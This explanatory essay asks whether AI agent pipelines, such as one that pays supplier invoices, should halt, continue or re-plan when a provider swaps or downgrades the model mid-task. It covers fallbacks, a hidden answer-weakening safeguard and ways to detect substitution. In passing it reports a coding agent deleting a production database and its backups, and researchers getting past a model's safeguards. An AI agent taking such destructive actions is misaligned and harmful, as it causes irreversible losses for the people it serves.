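# When AI agent pipelines should halt rather than degrade gracefully

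## When an agent's model changes before the job is done

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and ordinary software carries them out. Given a goal, such as paying the month's supplier invoices, an agent works through as many steps as it needs, opening files, querying databases and sending messages. This can take hours. Many companies that run agents rent access to the models from a provider such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, and the provider can change what it supplies while a job is still running.

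An agent's model can change in several ways. In a *swap*, a different model takes over, which may be better or worse. *Throttling* limits how many requests, how much output or how much reasoning a model may use. A *downgrade* is a swap to a less capable model, or a cut in the same model's precision or reasoning effort. Providers document some of these changes. Anthropic's developer page *Refusals and fallback* explains that several Claude models can decline a request and that another Claude model will usually answer it. Its page for ordinary users, *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, explains that some higher-risk requests fall back to a less capable model. Evaluators also saw Claude Fable 5 give way to the older Claude Opus 4.8 partway through long agent tasks, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

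Whoever runs the agent then has to decide whether it should stop, carry on with the new model, or change its plan. Software engineers have a strong habit of keeping systems running, which has worked well for web services. It suits agents less well, partly because of how people build them.

### The model and the harness

A language model takes in text and puts out text. It cannot open a file or move money itself. Those actions go through the *harness*, the ordinary code around the model that sends requests, runs tool calls and can block them. *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) gives the formula "Agent = Model + Harness" and counts all code and configuration outside the model as harness. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) cites Anthropic's documentation, which describes the company's programming tool, Claude Code, as the harness and Claude as the model inside it.

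The harness and the model work in a loop. The harness assembles a text from the instructions, the task and the results so far, and sends it to the model. The model's reply may include a request to use a tool, such as one that looks up a supplier or sends a payment. The harness runs the tool or refuses to, adds the result to the text and sends it all back. The loop ends when the model returns a final answer or the harness cuts it off. According to *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026), the harness's work includes determining which tools the model may call, how to recover from failures, and when execution may stop. A stopping rule can therefore sit in ordinary code, which runs the same way whichever model is in use, so a model of doubtful quality need not judge its own fitness.

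There is some disagreement about how far the harness should check the model. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) assigns all reasoning to the model, and the harness does not second-guess its outputs. *What makes a harness a harness* recommends comparing what the agent claims with the actual state and giving the sensitive parts to ordinary code. The second approach looks like the better starting point if the model can change partway through a job, since the first is tidy only as long as the model stays the same.

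Larger tasks often use several models. An *agent pipeline* is a chain of steps in which one or more language models plan, call tools and check results to complete a task. A *component model* is a language model that does one of those steps. *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* describes OpAgent, a system for navigating websites that has four such parts, including a planner and a summarizer. Routing rules in the harness can assign a different model to each subtask, so one component can change while the others stay the same.

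A harness also reflects the model its engineers built it for. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up tasks too early as it neared its context limit, the amount of text it can take in at once, so the engineers added context resets to the harness. Anthropic warns that such fixes become outdated as models improve. A downgrade creates the opposite problem, since the harness may lack a guard that the stronger model didn't need.

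### Why an agent's error differs from a chatbot's

In *Designing for Doubt*, Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026) call a chatbot's failures informational and an agent's operational. If a chatbot gets a fact wrong, the reader can notice, correct or ignore the error, and nothing outside the conversation has changed. An agent may already have altered a record or sent money by mistake by the time anyone reads about it.

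They trace the difficulty to three properties. First, many of an agent's actions are hard or impossible to reverse. From here on, an *irreversible action* is one whose effects nobody can undo without unacceptable expense or effort, such as a payment or a deletion. Second, errors compound because later steps build on earlier unverified assumptions. Third, the decision to proceed usually leaves no trace, because the agent fills a gap with a guess without recording either one or giving a person a chance to step in.

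Speed makes all of this worse. In April 2026, a coding agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 misinterpreted a routine task and deleted the entire production database of PocketOS, a rental management platform, along with all its backups. The deletion took nine seconds, according to the summary in the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), and the outage lasted 30 hours. Nobody had swapped the model, so the case isn't evidence about swaps, but it shows how little time a human reader may have once an agent has permission to act.

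### An agent that pays invoices

The rest of the discussion uses the example of a company that receives supplier invoices as PDFs and pays them in batches through an agent pipeline. A planning model sorts the batch and lays out the steps. An extracting model reads each PDF and returns a short record of the supplier, invoice number, amount, currency and due date. A checking model compares the record with the company's purchase order and flags any mismatch. If there is no flag, the harness calls a payment tool, which sends the money without a person reviewing that payment first.

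Companies are already close to this. In October 2026 Visa and two billing firms, BILL and Billtrust, announced a pilot in which BILL's agent starts and completes business invoice payments without human authentication. The agent holds a digital stand-in for the customer's payment details and clear directions on what to pay and how, according to Business Standard's *Visa teams up with billing firms to enable AI-driven invoice payments* (2026). The pilot covers only approved invoices (Bramwell, *BILL Payment Agent Completes Approved Invoice Payments in First Live Supplier-Portal Pilot*, 2026). The extraction step is further along. Forrester's *Top Agentic AI Use Cases For AP Automation In 2026* describes invoice capture as something many organisations already run without staff, though an analyst's blog post is weak evidence of how many do.

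Other products have people supervise the agent much more closely. The agent in Microsoft's *Payables Agent overview* monitors a mailbox, extracts the data from each PDF, identifies the supplier and drafts an invoice for a human supervisor to review, but does not pay it. The example here has no such supervisor, which makes a change of model dangerous.

About halfway through a batch, the provider replaces the extracting model with a weaker one. The planner, the checker and the payment tool stay the same. Nothing crashes, and the new extractor returns records in the same format, with the same fields filled in. *MeshHeal* (2026), a study of networks of agents, tests this kind of change by replacing an agent's model with a weaker one while keeping the agent's identifier, declared abilities and links to other agents the same, so no label shows the other agents that the model has changed.

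Suppose the weaker extractor sometimes picks up an invoice's subtotal instead of its total, or misses a line that deducts a deposit. The checker compares the amount with the purchase order, but it has to allow some difference because part deliveries and freight charges can legitimately change the total. It will catch an absurd amount but may let a plausible error through, especially if the engineers set its tolerance based on the old extractor's mistakes.

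### Stop, continue or re-plan

When the swap happens, the agent has paid some invoices in the batch. It has amounts for others but has not paid them, and it has not opened the rest.

The first response is to *halt*, which means to stop taking actions, save the state of the task and tell someone. The harness refuses the next call to the payment tool, records which invoices fall into which group, and sends the accounts clerk a message that gives the change of model as the reason. Killing the program would only stop the actions, and the clerk would have to work out from bank statements how far the batch had got. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian describe a similar pause, which they call *informed abstention*. It blocks the next tool call, names the condition that does not hold, and tries to recover by asking for the missing information, running one limited check, or passing the decision, with the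 full context, to a person. The task stays open throughout. Microsoft's agent does something similar but more modest when it cannot identify a supplier. It stops and asks, and if the supervisor tells it to create a new supplier record, that record stays blocked until a person unblocks it.

To *continue* is to leave the remaining steps alone and let the weaker model do the extractor's work. The weaker model is now a *fallback*, a second way of getting a result when the first has failed, and the point at which it takes over is the *handoff*. The company may have good reason to continue because it tested the replacement in advance on its own invoices, including batches that the original model had begun. Such a replacement is a *qualified fallback*. Or the company may have no reason at all, because nobody noticed the swap. Payments go out at the same pace in both cases, so an outside observer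 could not tell them apart.

To *re-plan* is to revise the remaining steps to suit what the available model can be trusted to do. The weaker extractor might handle only fixed-layout invoices, while scanned and handwritten ones go to the clerk. Or it might read everything, while the harness prepares the payments and holds them until a person releases them. Both plans keep part of the work moving and remove the weaker model from the part where its mistakes would do the most harm. In the example, the original planner is still in place and can help write the new plan. If the provider had replaced the planner instead, the weaker model would be setting its own limits, and the company would do better with a reduced plan that its staff had written beforehand.

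Halting is cautious only if it leaves the system in a *safe state*, a condition in which it can remain without unacceptable risk. Unpaid invoices can usually wait overnight with little risk, but if the agent halts after the bank has sent a payment and before the company's ledger records it, the next run may pay the same invoice again. Some systems can't easily reach a safe state. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal study of how people can interrupt AI agents, includes a scenario in which an agent runs desalination plants. Halting the agent leaves the plants down, capacity takes days to return, and the population has no other water in the meantime.

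### The case for carrying on, and the case against

*Graceful degradation* means carrying on with reduced function after a part fails. Google Cloud's *Design for graceful degradation* gives the example of Google Search, which under heavy load favours higher-ranked pages and may lose some accuracy, then recomputes its results once the load falls. Slightly worse results are far better for the searcher than an error message. AWS's *REL05-BP01 Implement graceful degradation to transform applicable hard dependencies into soft dependencies* gives similar advice. If a shop's recommendation system fails, the shop should still display everything else. If one operation in a batch fails, the component should process the others and log the failure.

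Much of this carries over to invoices. Suppliers are waiting for their money, some contracts charge for late payment, and the weaker model may read a cleanly printed invoice as well as the stronger one did. If the weaker model would have made no harmful error in the rest of the batch, halting was a *spurious stop*, and the delay and the clerk's work gained the company nothing. An agent that halts at every change of model could easily be less useful than a worse model that finishes the job. Re-planning is a possible compromise, but it still requires somebody to know what the weaker model can do.

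The opposing argument starts from how language models fail. Unlike a database, which returns an error code when it cannot answer, a language model that answers badly still returns fluent, plausible text, as *Agent Delivery Engineering Predictive Reliability Framework* (2026) points out. This is *silent degradation*, a fall in quality that triggers no error, label or alarm. In a chain of agents, the damage may appear far from the component that caused it. In the invoice example, an underpaid supplier might complain weeks later, and an overpaid one might never report the mistake.

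The comparison with Google Search also fails when it comes to correcting errors. A searcher sees the poorer results and can try again, and the service improves them when the load drops. But when the stronger extractor returns, nothing recalculates the payments sent while it was unavailable, so the errors in them remain.

Advocates of graceful degradation allow for some of this. AWS treats the choice as partly a business decision and suggests that payment processing might put consistency ahead of availability. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a proposed architecture for systems of agents, leaves the choice to policy, so a customer-support assistant may give a limited answer while a safety-critical controller may halt. In both cases, it requires the system to record its degraded mode and prevent anyone from mistaking it for normal operation. The invoice pipeline does not yet meet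 that requirement, because the weaker extractor's records look just like the earlier ones. Unless the harness checks which model produced each record, the agent will continue by default.

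## How models are swapped, throttled and downgraded during a task

In the invoice example, a weaker extractor took over halfway through a batch and left no sign of it in the records. Some real changes of model are just as hard to see. Others stop the pipeline with an error, or come with a label that the harness can read if somebody wrote the code to read it. The company that runs the pipeline, here called the operator, has to plan for at least six events:

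- A safety classifier, a program that screens a model's requests and answers for dangerous content, declines a request and another model answers it.
- A gateway, which is software that forwards requests to one of several models, switches to another model or provider after an error.
- The provider points an existing model name at a different model.
- The provider suddenly withdraws a model.
- A rate limit blocks requests, or a changed setting reduces how much the model reasons.
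- A fault in the provider's serving software lowers the quality of the answers under the same model name.

Most of the cases below involve Anthropic, which has published long accounts of its own failures. The cases are therefore a poor guide to which provider is least reliable.

### Anthropic's fallback rules

Anthropic runs safety classifiers on its recent models, including Claude Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. The classifiers look for requests that could help with cyberattacks, biological harm or the development of competing AI models. They also look for attempts to extract the model's internal reasoning and for some other breaches of Anthropic's usage policy. According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, a probe on Opus 5 reads the model's internal activations (the numbers the model computes while processing text) on every request and passes anything it flags to a second check.

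Even a batch of invoices could conceivably trigger the checks on Opus 5 and 5.5, for example if it included a bill for penetration testing or one from a firm that sells toxins to laboratories. Anthropic tells users of those models that the checks cover everything the model reads, including files, search results and content from connected services. It also acknowledges that harmless work in security, biology and machine learning can trigger its classifiers.

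If a classifier declines the extractor's request, the harness still receives a response from Anthropic's API with the status code HTTP 200, which means success. Only a field inside the response marks it as a refusal, so monitoring that counts failed requests misses it. Anthropic's batch service, which processes many requests together, also gives a refused item the result type "succeeded". Anthropic advises developers to count refusals and fallback answers separately and to set an alert on the gap between the two. A refusal can also arrive partway through an answer, in which case the developer should discard the partial answer.

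On the API, another model takes over only if the operator has asked for a fallback. The operator can name up to three models for the API to try in order, or let Anthropic choose the replacement based on the policy area that the classifier reports. Anthropic suggests the named list for operators who want a model they have qualified for their application. Leaving the choice to Anthropic takes less upkeep, but the company can change its recommendations and doesn't publish the routing for each model, so the operator can't be sure of having tested the model that takes over.

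Anthropic's user-facing apps, by contrast, switch models automatically, show a notice, and stay on the weaker model until the user switches back. If the user turns automatic switching off, the app pauses instead, and the user can edit the message or manually send it to a weaker model. Claude Code has the same setting, so its users can choose to have a task stop instead of switching models, without writing any code.

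The fallback runs only when a classifier declines a request. If the requested model hits a rate limit, is overloaded or has a server error, the API returns that error unchanged, so operators can't rely on the fallback to keep a pipeline running during an outage. Anthropic's documentation gives no reason for this, but the rule fits the fallback's purpose. Anthropic sets each model's safeguards according to what that model can do, so a request that is too risky for a strong model may be acceptable for a weaker one. A rate limit, by contrast, doesn't depend on what the request contains.

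If the fallback model is overloaded or over its rate limit, the API doesn't attempt the fallback. It returns the original refusal, along with the name of a model to retry directly. The operator sees a refusal and can easily miss that the immediate problem is capacity. Anthropic tells developers to make sure the fallback model's rate limits can handle the refusals they expect, but that won't help if the models fail together. On 3 September 2026, Mythos 5.1, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 all had elevated errors for about three hours, according to Pulsetic's *Claude Status · History · Incident #6939* (2026), so falling back from one of them to another might not have helped.

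For about an hour after a successful fallback, the API sends later requests in the same conversation straight to the model that answered, provided those requests also allow fallbacks. This avoids paying for attempts that the classifier would probably block again, since the offending text is still in the conversation. But one suspicious invoice could leave the weaker model processing all the invoices after it, including ones that no classifier would have flagged. Anthropic describes this routing as best-effort and warns that the API may try the original model again at any time, so a job that runs for several hours could switch back and forth between the two.

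The fallback setting doesn't carry over to model calls made from inside a tool, so a subagent (a second agent that the first one starts to do part of the job) needs its own fallback. Anthropic's batch service doesn't offer server-side fallback, so the operator has to collect the refused items and resubmit them. If the operator controls fallback through a shared switch, its state may not match what each request needs, which can leave some requests without a fallback. Anthropic recommends setting fallback on each request.

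How often refusals interrupt an agent depends on the work. Terminal-Bench 2.1 is a set of 89 coding tasks that an agent does through a command line. Anthropic ran it on Fable 5 and on Mythos 5, which has the same weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) but lacks some of the safeguards. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), 20.9% of Fable 5's trials hit a refusal and continued on Opus 4.8 to the end. Fable 5 averaged 84.3%, against 88% for Mythos 5 and 82.7% for Opus 4.8 on its own. If the uninterrupted trials went as well for Fable 5 as for Mythos 5, the interrupted ones lost about 18 percentage points on average. This estimate is rough because scores vary between runs, and it doesn't separate the effect of using a weaker model from the effect of changing models partway. Command-line work also resembles hacking much more than invoice processing does, so an invoice pipeline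 should see far fewer refusals.

### The hidden safeguard in Claude Fable 5

With the fallback, an operator can at least find out which model answered. When Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, one of its safeguards did not give users this information.

In the original system card passage, quoted in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026), Anthropic announced that it would limit Claude's effectiveness on requests for help with developing frontier LLMs, the most capable language models, and that users would not be able to see this. Examples of such requests included building systems for training these models and designing chips for machine learning. The company expected the limits to affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

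Anthropic restricted this work because Claude might speed up other developers who were building equally risky systems without equally strong safeguards. Its terms already banned using Claude to develop competing models, but that ban does little to slow down the people most willing to break it.

Researchers objected almost at once. AI researcher Nathan Lambert called the announcement "appalling", and Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, called it "shockingly hostile", according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. Critics worried that the restrictions, and especially the secrecy, would hinder academic research. Willison disliked the idea of a model that secretly corrupts its answers to slow research that might conflict with Anthropic's goals.

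The secrecy is the worst part for operators. If they don't know an answer was deliberately weakened, they may build on it and spend days looking for the fault in their own code. A refusal would let them try another model instead.

Anthropic reversed the policy on 11 June. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the company's explanation, which was mostly about speed. Anthropic said that people can probe a visible safeguard to find its limits, so making it robust takes time. It could target a hidden safeguard more narrowly and release the model quickly with very few false positives. Anthropic called its choice of the hidden safeguard "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised. From that week, flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, as they already did for cybersecurity and biology, and the API would return a reason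 for each refusal.

Anthropic's original argument has some merit, since a narrower filter disturbs fewer innocent users. But the argument is based only on the number of false positives, not on how much harm each one does. A researcher wrongly flagged by a visible safeguard loses a few minutes and knows why. If the safeguard is hidden, the researcher gets a bad answer and has no particular reason to doubt it.

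The hidden safeguard altered the answers of the model that the user had asked for. In the original system card, in a passage that Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* also reproduces, Anthropic stated that Fable 5 would *not* fall back to a different model. It would instead modify the prompt, use steering vectors (numbers added to a model's internal activations to shift its behaviour) or apply parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which trains a small set of weights and leaves the rest alone. In the revised card, Anthropic describes this first version as "runtime modification of Claude's capabilities" and reports that early prototypes caused repeated reasoning failures. Some accounts differ. Tech Jack Solutions, for example, describes a silent reroute to Opus 4.8, but the reroute to that model came later, as the remedy.

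A harness can compare the model it requested with the model named in the response and halt if they differ. That check would catch a labelled reroute, but it would not have flagged Fable 5 in its first days, because the name in the response was correct.

### The suspension of Fable 5

Shortly after announcing the visible fallback, Anthropic had to withdraw the model altogether. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June, it received a US government directive suspending access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that day. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

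The government had learned of a report in which Amazon researchers got around Fable 5's safeguards and had the model identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and it disputed the order but complied. The government lifted the controls on 30 June and general access resumed on 1 July, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The suspension also covered AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry, so buying the model through another company's cloud would not have helped. The risk isn't limited to Anthropic. Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026) reports that OpenAI was also asked to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

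According to the newsletter Claude Marketplaces, calls to Fable 5 through the API returned errors, while new sessions in Anthropic's own products opened on the user's default model or on Opus 4.8. Sessions already in progress ended in errors, according to The Executive Brief's *US export order shuts off Anthropic Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Such an error is a crash rather than a halt unless the harness saves the task's state and alerts someone.

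Many operators use Anthropic's models through another company's product, and that company decides what happens when a model becomes unavailable. GitLab, which makes tools for software developers, offered Fable 5 in its agent chat. Users who had selected it got errors until GitLab removed it from its AI Gateway, and then had to choose another model by hand, according to GitLab's *Duo* (2026). By contrast, customers' custom agents set to Fable 5 in Notion's workspace software would use Opus 4.8 instead, according to the status message in Pulsetic's *Notion Status · History · Incident #4596* (2026). The Notion incident stayed open for almost 19 days.

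Notion switched its agents deliberately and announced it, but a gateway can switch models automatically. The operator gives it a list of models, and when a request to one fails, the gateway sends it to the next, possibly at a different provider. This keeps the pipeline running, but it replaces an error the harness could have acted on with an ordinary answer from another model. The harness can detect the switch only if the gateway passes on the name of the model that answered. Without automatic switching, the provider's error reaches the agent. When Anthropic had trouble serving Opus 5 and Fable 5 on 24 August 2026, users of the code editor Cursor had agent turns fail, according to Pulsetic's *Cursor Status · History · Incident #6634* (2026).

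Opus 4.8, the obvious replacement for Fable 5, also had problems during the suspension. IsDown (2026), an outage tracker, lists elevated errors on Opus 4.8 about an hour after the suspension notice. It gives no cause, so traffic from displaced Fable 5 users may or may not have been responsible. Opus 4.8 had another 42 minutes of elevated errors on 17 June, according to Anthropic's *Elevated errors for Claude Opus 4.8* (2026).

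When Fable 5 came back, Anthropic had added a classifier that blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Rentier Digital, a personal blog, reports that the benchmark project BridgeMind reran its tests the day after the relaunch and that 9 of 12 debugging tasks switched to Opus 4.8 partway through. BridgeMind scored those nine as zero, so the fall in its debugging score from 86.2 to 25.9 mostly reflects how often the fallback was triggered and doesn't measure how well Opus 4.8 did the work. Twelve tasks is also a tiny sample. Still, an operator who had measured the fallback rate in early June would have needed to measure it again in July, even though the model's name hadn't changed.

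### Model names that return a different model

When Anthropic retires a model, calls to the old name fail, which is inconvenient but can't be mistaken for normal operation. Claude Marketplaces gives the example of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic retired on 15 June 2026.

The Chinese developer DeepSeek has often changed the model behind a name while keeping the name. When it released V4.1 Flash on 10 September 2026, it announced that all requests for V4 Pro, its larger model, would go to V4.1 Flash from 14 September, at a lower price, until a V4.1 Pro was ready (DeepSeek, 2026). *DeepSeek v4 Pro discontinuation (email)* (lionkor, 2026) reproduces an email in which the company told API users that V4.1 Flash had surpassed V4 Pro on all key metrics.

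DeepSeek dropped the V4 Pro reroute before the deadline, according to Yotta Labs (2026), and DeepSeek's *Change Log* (2026) confirms that V4 Pro remains available because users asked for it. In a less noticed reroute that did go ahead, DeepSeek retired V4 Flash and an experimental vision model, and it now sends requests under either name to V4.1 Flash "temporarily", with no end date.

Developers had objected to the V4 Pro plan even though they expected the replacement to be cheaper and mostly better. The AI Downside's *DeepSeek Is Retiring V4 Pro and Routing You to Flash* (2026) relays two of their complaints. One developer said that people who have validated a workflow on V4 Pro may not want to start testing V4.1 Flash on live work. Another, who runs education software, has to repeat a content safety review whenever the model changes.

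A replacement model can be better on most tests and still be worse at the one thing a particular pipeline needs. In DeepSeek's own tests, V4.1 Flash beat V4 Pro on Terminal-Bench 2.1, by 90.6 to 87.9. But on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, V4.1 Flash scored 36.8 without tools, while V4 Pro had scored 42.7.

DeepSeek also routinely upgrades models in place. Between May 2024 and April 2026, the name deepseek-chat pointed to at least ten successive models or versions, and developers did not have to change their code. Most of these changes were improvements, but even a better extractor could cause problems for the invoice pipeline, because the checker's tolerance suits the old one and the new one may make fewer mistakes but of a different kind. A batch running during an upgrade could also start on one version and finish on another.

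### Rate limits and reduced reasoning

A rate limit is fairly easy to handle because it normally produces an error, which the harness can detect before waiting to retry. However, many clients retrying at once can prolong an overload. Fallbacks make usage harder to calculate. On Anthropic's API, every attempt counts against the limit of the model that ran it, even if it ends in a refusal. A single turn by an agent with several subagents can produce several refusals, each using up part of the limit before any fallback model starts work.

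A cut in reasoning effort is harder to spot, because the model still answers. In March 2026, Anthropic lowered the default effort in Claude Code from high to medium. At high effort, the model sometimes reasoned for so long that the program appeared to have frozen. In the company's tests, medium effort gave slightly worse results with much less delay on most tasks. Users soon complained that Claude Code seemed less intelligent, and Anthropic restored the high default on 7 April, according to its *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*.

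Anthropic explained this change in a dialog inside the program and later added other notices, but most users stayed on medium effort. When an agent runs overnight, nobody is there to read a dialog. Setting the effort level explicitly should at least protect an operator from changes to the default.

### Faults that lower quality under the same name

The most troublesome changes are the ones the provider doesn't know about. In August and early September 2025, three bugs lowered the quality of Claude's answers, according to InfoQ's (2025) summary of Anthropic's postmortem. One bug sent requests to servers configured for a different context length, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. The second, a wrong setting on some servers, corrupted output from Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 for four days and from Sonnet 4 for a little over a week. The third, a compiler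 bug, disrupted how the software picked the most probable next words and affected Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

The 16% is the share of requests that the bug affected, and many of those may still have received good answers. This partly explains why the faults were hard to find. Anthropic also serves Claude on three kinds of hardware, and each bug produced different symptoms at different rates on different platforms, so users' complaints did not point to any one cause.

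On 26 March 2026, Anthropic changed Claude Code to clear old reasoning from any session idle for more than an hour. It was supposed to do this once, when the user came back, but a bug made it do so on every turn for the rest of the session. Claude kept editing files and calling tools with less and less record of why it had chosen to. Users noticed forgetfulness, repetition and odd tool choices.

The bug got past human and automated code reviews, several layers of automated tests, and Anthropic's own use of the product. Engineers took more than a week to find the cause, and fixed the bug on 10 April. On 16 April, after weeks of testing had shown no decline in performance, Anthropic added an instruction to keep answers short. A broader set of tests then showed a 3% drop on one evaluation for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and the company removed the instruction on 20 April.

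Anthropic stresses that the API was not affected by any of this, but the changes did reach the Claude Agent SDK, its toolkit for building agents, so people who build agents with it could still be affected. The model's weights had not changed. The fault was in the harness, which in this case Anthropic had written, so a check on the model's name would again have missed it.

Operators may not be able to rely on a provider's assurances about model quality. In the 2025 postmortem, quoted in Willison's *Anthropic*, the company stated that it never reduces quality because of demand, time of day or server load. Nothing in the later cases contradicts that. But in April 2026 it made a broader claim, "We never intentionally degrade our models," and less than seven weeks later it released Fable 5 with a safeguard designed to degrade the model's answers to a small share of requests. The company disclosed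 the safeguard in the system card, but users who read it still could not have told which of their answers had been weakened.

### Which events an operator can see

The table groups the events by what the operator receives when they happen. Notices outside the response, such as those on a status page or in a change log, are a separate group because a harness won't receive them unless someone connects it to the source.

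| What reaches the operator | Event | Documented case |
|---|---|---|
| Error | Rate limit, overload or server error | Anthropic's API returns it unchanged and doesn't try a fallback |
| Error | Sudden withdrawal | API calls to Claude Fable 5, June 2026 |
| Error | Retired name that stops working | Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, June 2026 |
| Label in a successful response | Classifier declines, no fallback set | Refusal with status HTTP 200 |
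| Label in a successful response | Classifier declines, fallback answers | Response names the model that answered |
| Label in a successful response | Classifier declines, fallback overloaded | Refusal, with the name of a model to retry |
| Depends on the gateway | Gateway switches model after an error | The harness can tell only if the gateway passes on the model's name |
| Notice outside the response | Vendor substitutes another model | Notion's custom agents, June 2026 |
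| Notice outside the response | Name returns a different model | DeepSeek V4 Flash, September 2026 |
| Notice outside the response | Lower default reasoning effort | Claude Code, March 2026 |
| Nothing | Hidden safeguard weakens answers | Claude Fable 5 in its first days, June 2026 |
| Nothing | Fault in serving software or in the provider's harness | Claude models, August 2025; Claude Code, March 2026 |

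## Detecting that the model or its output has changed

A harness can respond to a model swap only if it can detect one. The easiest evidence to use is a label in the response that names the model. If the label is missing or unreliable, the operator can compare many responses with what the advertised model would have written, or have the harness check each output for errors. Leaving detection to the agent works badly because agents miss many wrong results and often use them even after a warning.

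### Labels in the response

A response from Anthropic's API can show a fallback in three places. The `model` field names the model that produced the answer. A `fallback` block marks the handoff and names both models and the policy area behind the refusal. The `usage.iterations` list has an entry for every attempt, and an entry of type `fallback_message` means a fallback model ran. That model may have refused too, so the harness also has to check that the response isn't a refusal.

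Suppose the extractor reads a whole batch in one conversation, and a classifier declines an invoice for penetration testing. The response for that invoice has all three marks. When the API routes later invoices straight to the weaker model, no model declines them, so their responses contain no `fallback` block. A harness that checks only for the block will record one affected invoice when there could be dozens. It should instead check for a `fallback_message` entry with no entry for the requested model, and compare the `model` field with the requested model's name.

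Streaming, in which the API sends an answer piece by piece, needs more care. The first piece names the model, but if a classifier triggers a switch to the fallback model partway through the answer, the harness has to get the new name from the `fallback` block or the last piece. The fallback model also continues from the text already written, so one model could write the supplier's name and another the amount. Without streaming, the API drops the unfinished text and the fallback model starts again, which is simpler for an extractor.

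It would also make sense for the harness to save the model's name with every record. If it halts later, the clerk can then recheck only the amounts that came from the weaker model.

Anthropic uses these field names, but other providers may mark a swap differently or not at all. Even an accurate model name would not have revealed Fable 5's hidden safeguard or the serving bugs of August 2025.

### Statistical audits of a provider

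The simplest way to check an unlabelled model is to ask it what it is. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested this on four open models and on *quantised* copies of them, which store their weights at lower precision to save memory. At best, the answers gave the model's family and developer. Direct questions about size or precision got a reliable answer less than 5% of the time. Adding an instruction that told the model it was Llama made its answers much less accurate.

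In earlier research, software trained to recognise a model's writing style told different models apart with about 98% accuracy. When Cai and colleagues tried it on quantised copies, it did no better than guessing. Style may therefore reveal a swap to another model, but it is little help in detecting a cut in precision.

A more careful audit compares the provider's answers with those of a trusted local copy of the advertised model. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* by Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), the auditor gets one answer to each prompt from the provider and many from the local copy. The auditor scores every answer by how predictable its words are to the local copy, then ranks the provider's answer among the local ones. If the provider is running the advertised model, its answer is equally likely to land at any rank, so the ranks should spread evenly over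 many prompts. If they bunch together, the provider is probably running a different model.

This assumes that the auditor knows the provider's settings. But honest providers choose different temperatures (which set how randomly the model chooses words), add their own system prompts and penalise repetition, usually without documenting it. A test can easily mistake these choices for a different model. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tries to tell the two apart, reasoning that a provider's settings shift all its answers together, while a model substituted only occasionally produces individual answers that stand out.

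Their audit gives each answer a score:

$$z = \frac{\sum_t (s_t - H_t)}{\sqrt{\sum_t \sigma_t^2}}$$

Here $s_t$ is the surprisal of the word (or piece of a word) at position $t$, which is higher when the advertised model assigns that word a lower probability. $H_t$ is the expected surprisal at that position, and $\sigma_t^2$ is its variance. The score is near zero for an answer that the advertised model might well have written, and high for one full of words it would rarely produce.

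The auditor then finds the single temperature that brings the sum of the scores closest to zero, which removes most of the effect of the provider's settings, and counts the answers that still score above 3. To set a limit on that count, the auditor runs the same procedure on a local copy under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations. The limit is high enough that an honest provider using any of these configurations would exceed it in at most about 5% of audits. In one setting, this meant flagging a provider if more than 7 of 200 answers scored above 3.

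Mei and colleagues tested the audit on 26 ordinary providers of two open models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B-it. It wrongly flagged each provider in at most 6.9% of simulated audits. They also simulated dishonest providers by mixing in answers from other models. The table shows the audit's *power*, the share of these cases it caught, when another model replaced Qwen3.8-27B for about 10% of 200 answers.

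| Substitute for Qwen3.8-27B | Power, short answers | Power, long answers |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, from another developer | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash, a smaller relative | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a relative with a different design | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release, from an outside provider | 0.33 | 0.69 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, from the developer's own platform | 0.42 | 0.00 |

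Across both models, the power was at least 0.69 in 13 of 16 settings. Doubling the number of answers to 400 raised the power for the previous release from the outside provider to 0.62 on short answers and 0.93 on long ones. It did not help with long answers from the developer's platform, where the power never exceeded 0.07 at any budget or substitution rate. The audit can also miss a cut in precision. Providers that served Qwen or Gemma with 4-bit weights passed the audit on short answers.

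An audit costs less than $0.16 in API charges and takes two to eight minutes on a graphics processor, so an operator could run one every day. But it requires the advertised model's weights, so outsiders can audit Qwen or Gemma this way but not Claude or GPT, whose weights are not public. For those models, the operator could regularly send some invoices with known answers and watch for a fall in accuracy. Cai and colleagues warn that a dishonest provider might recognise a fixed set of test questions and send them to the genuine model. The test invoices should therefore look like the others and change often.

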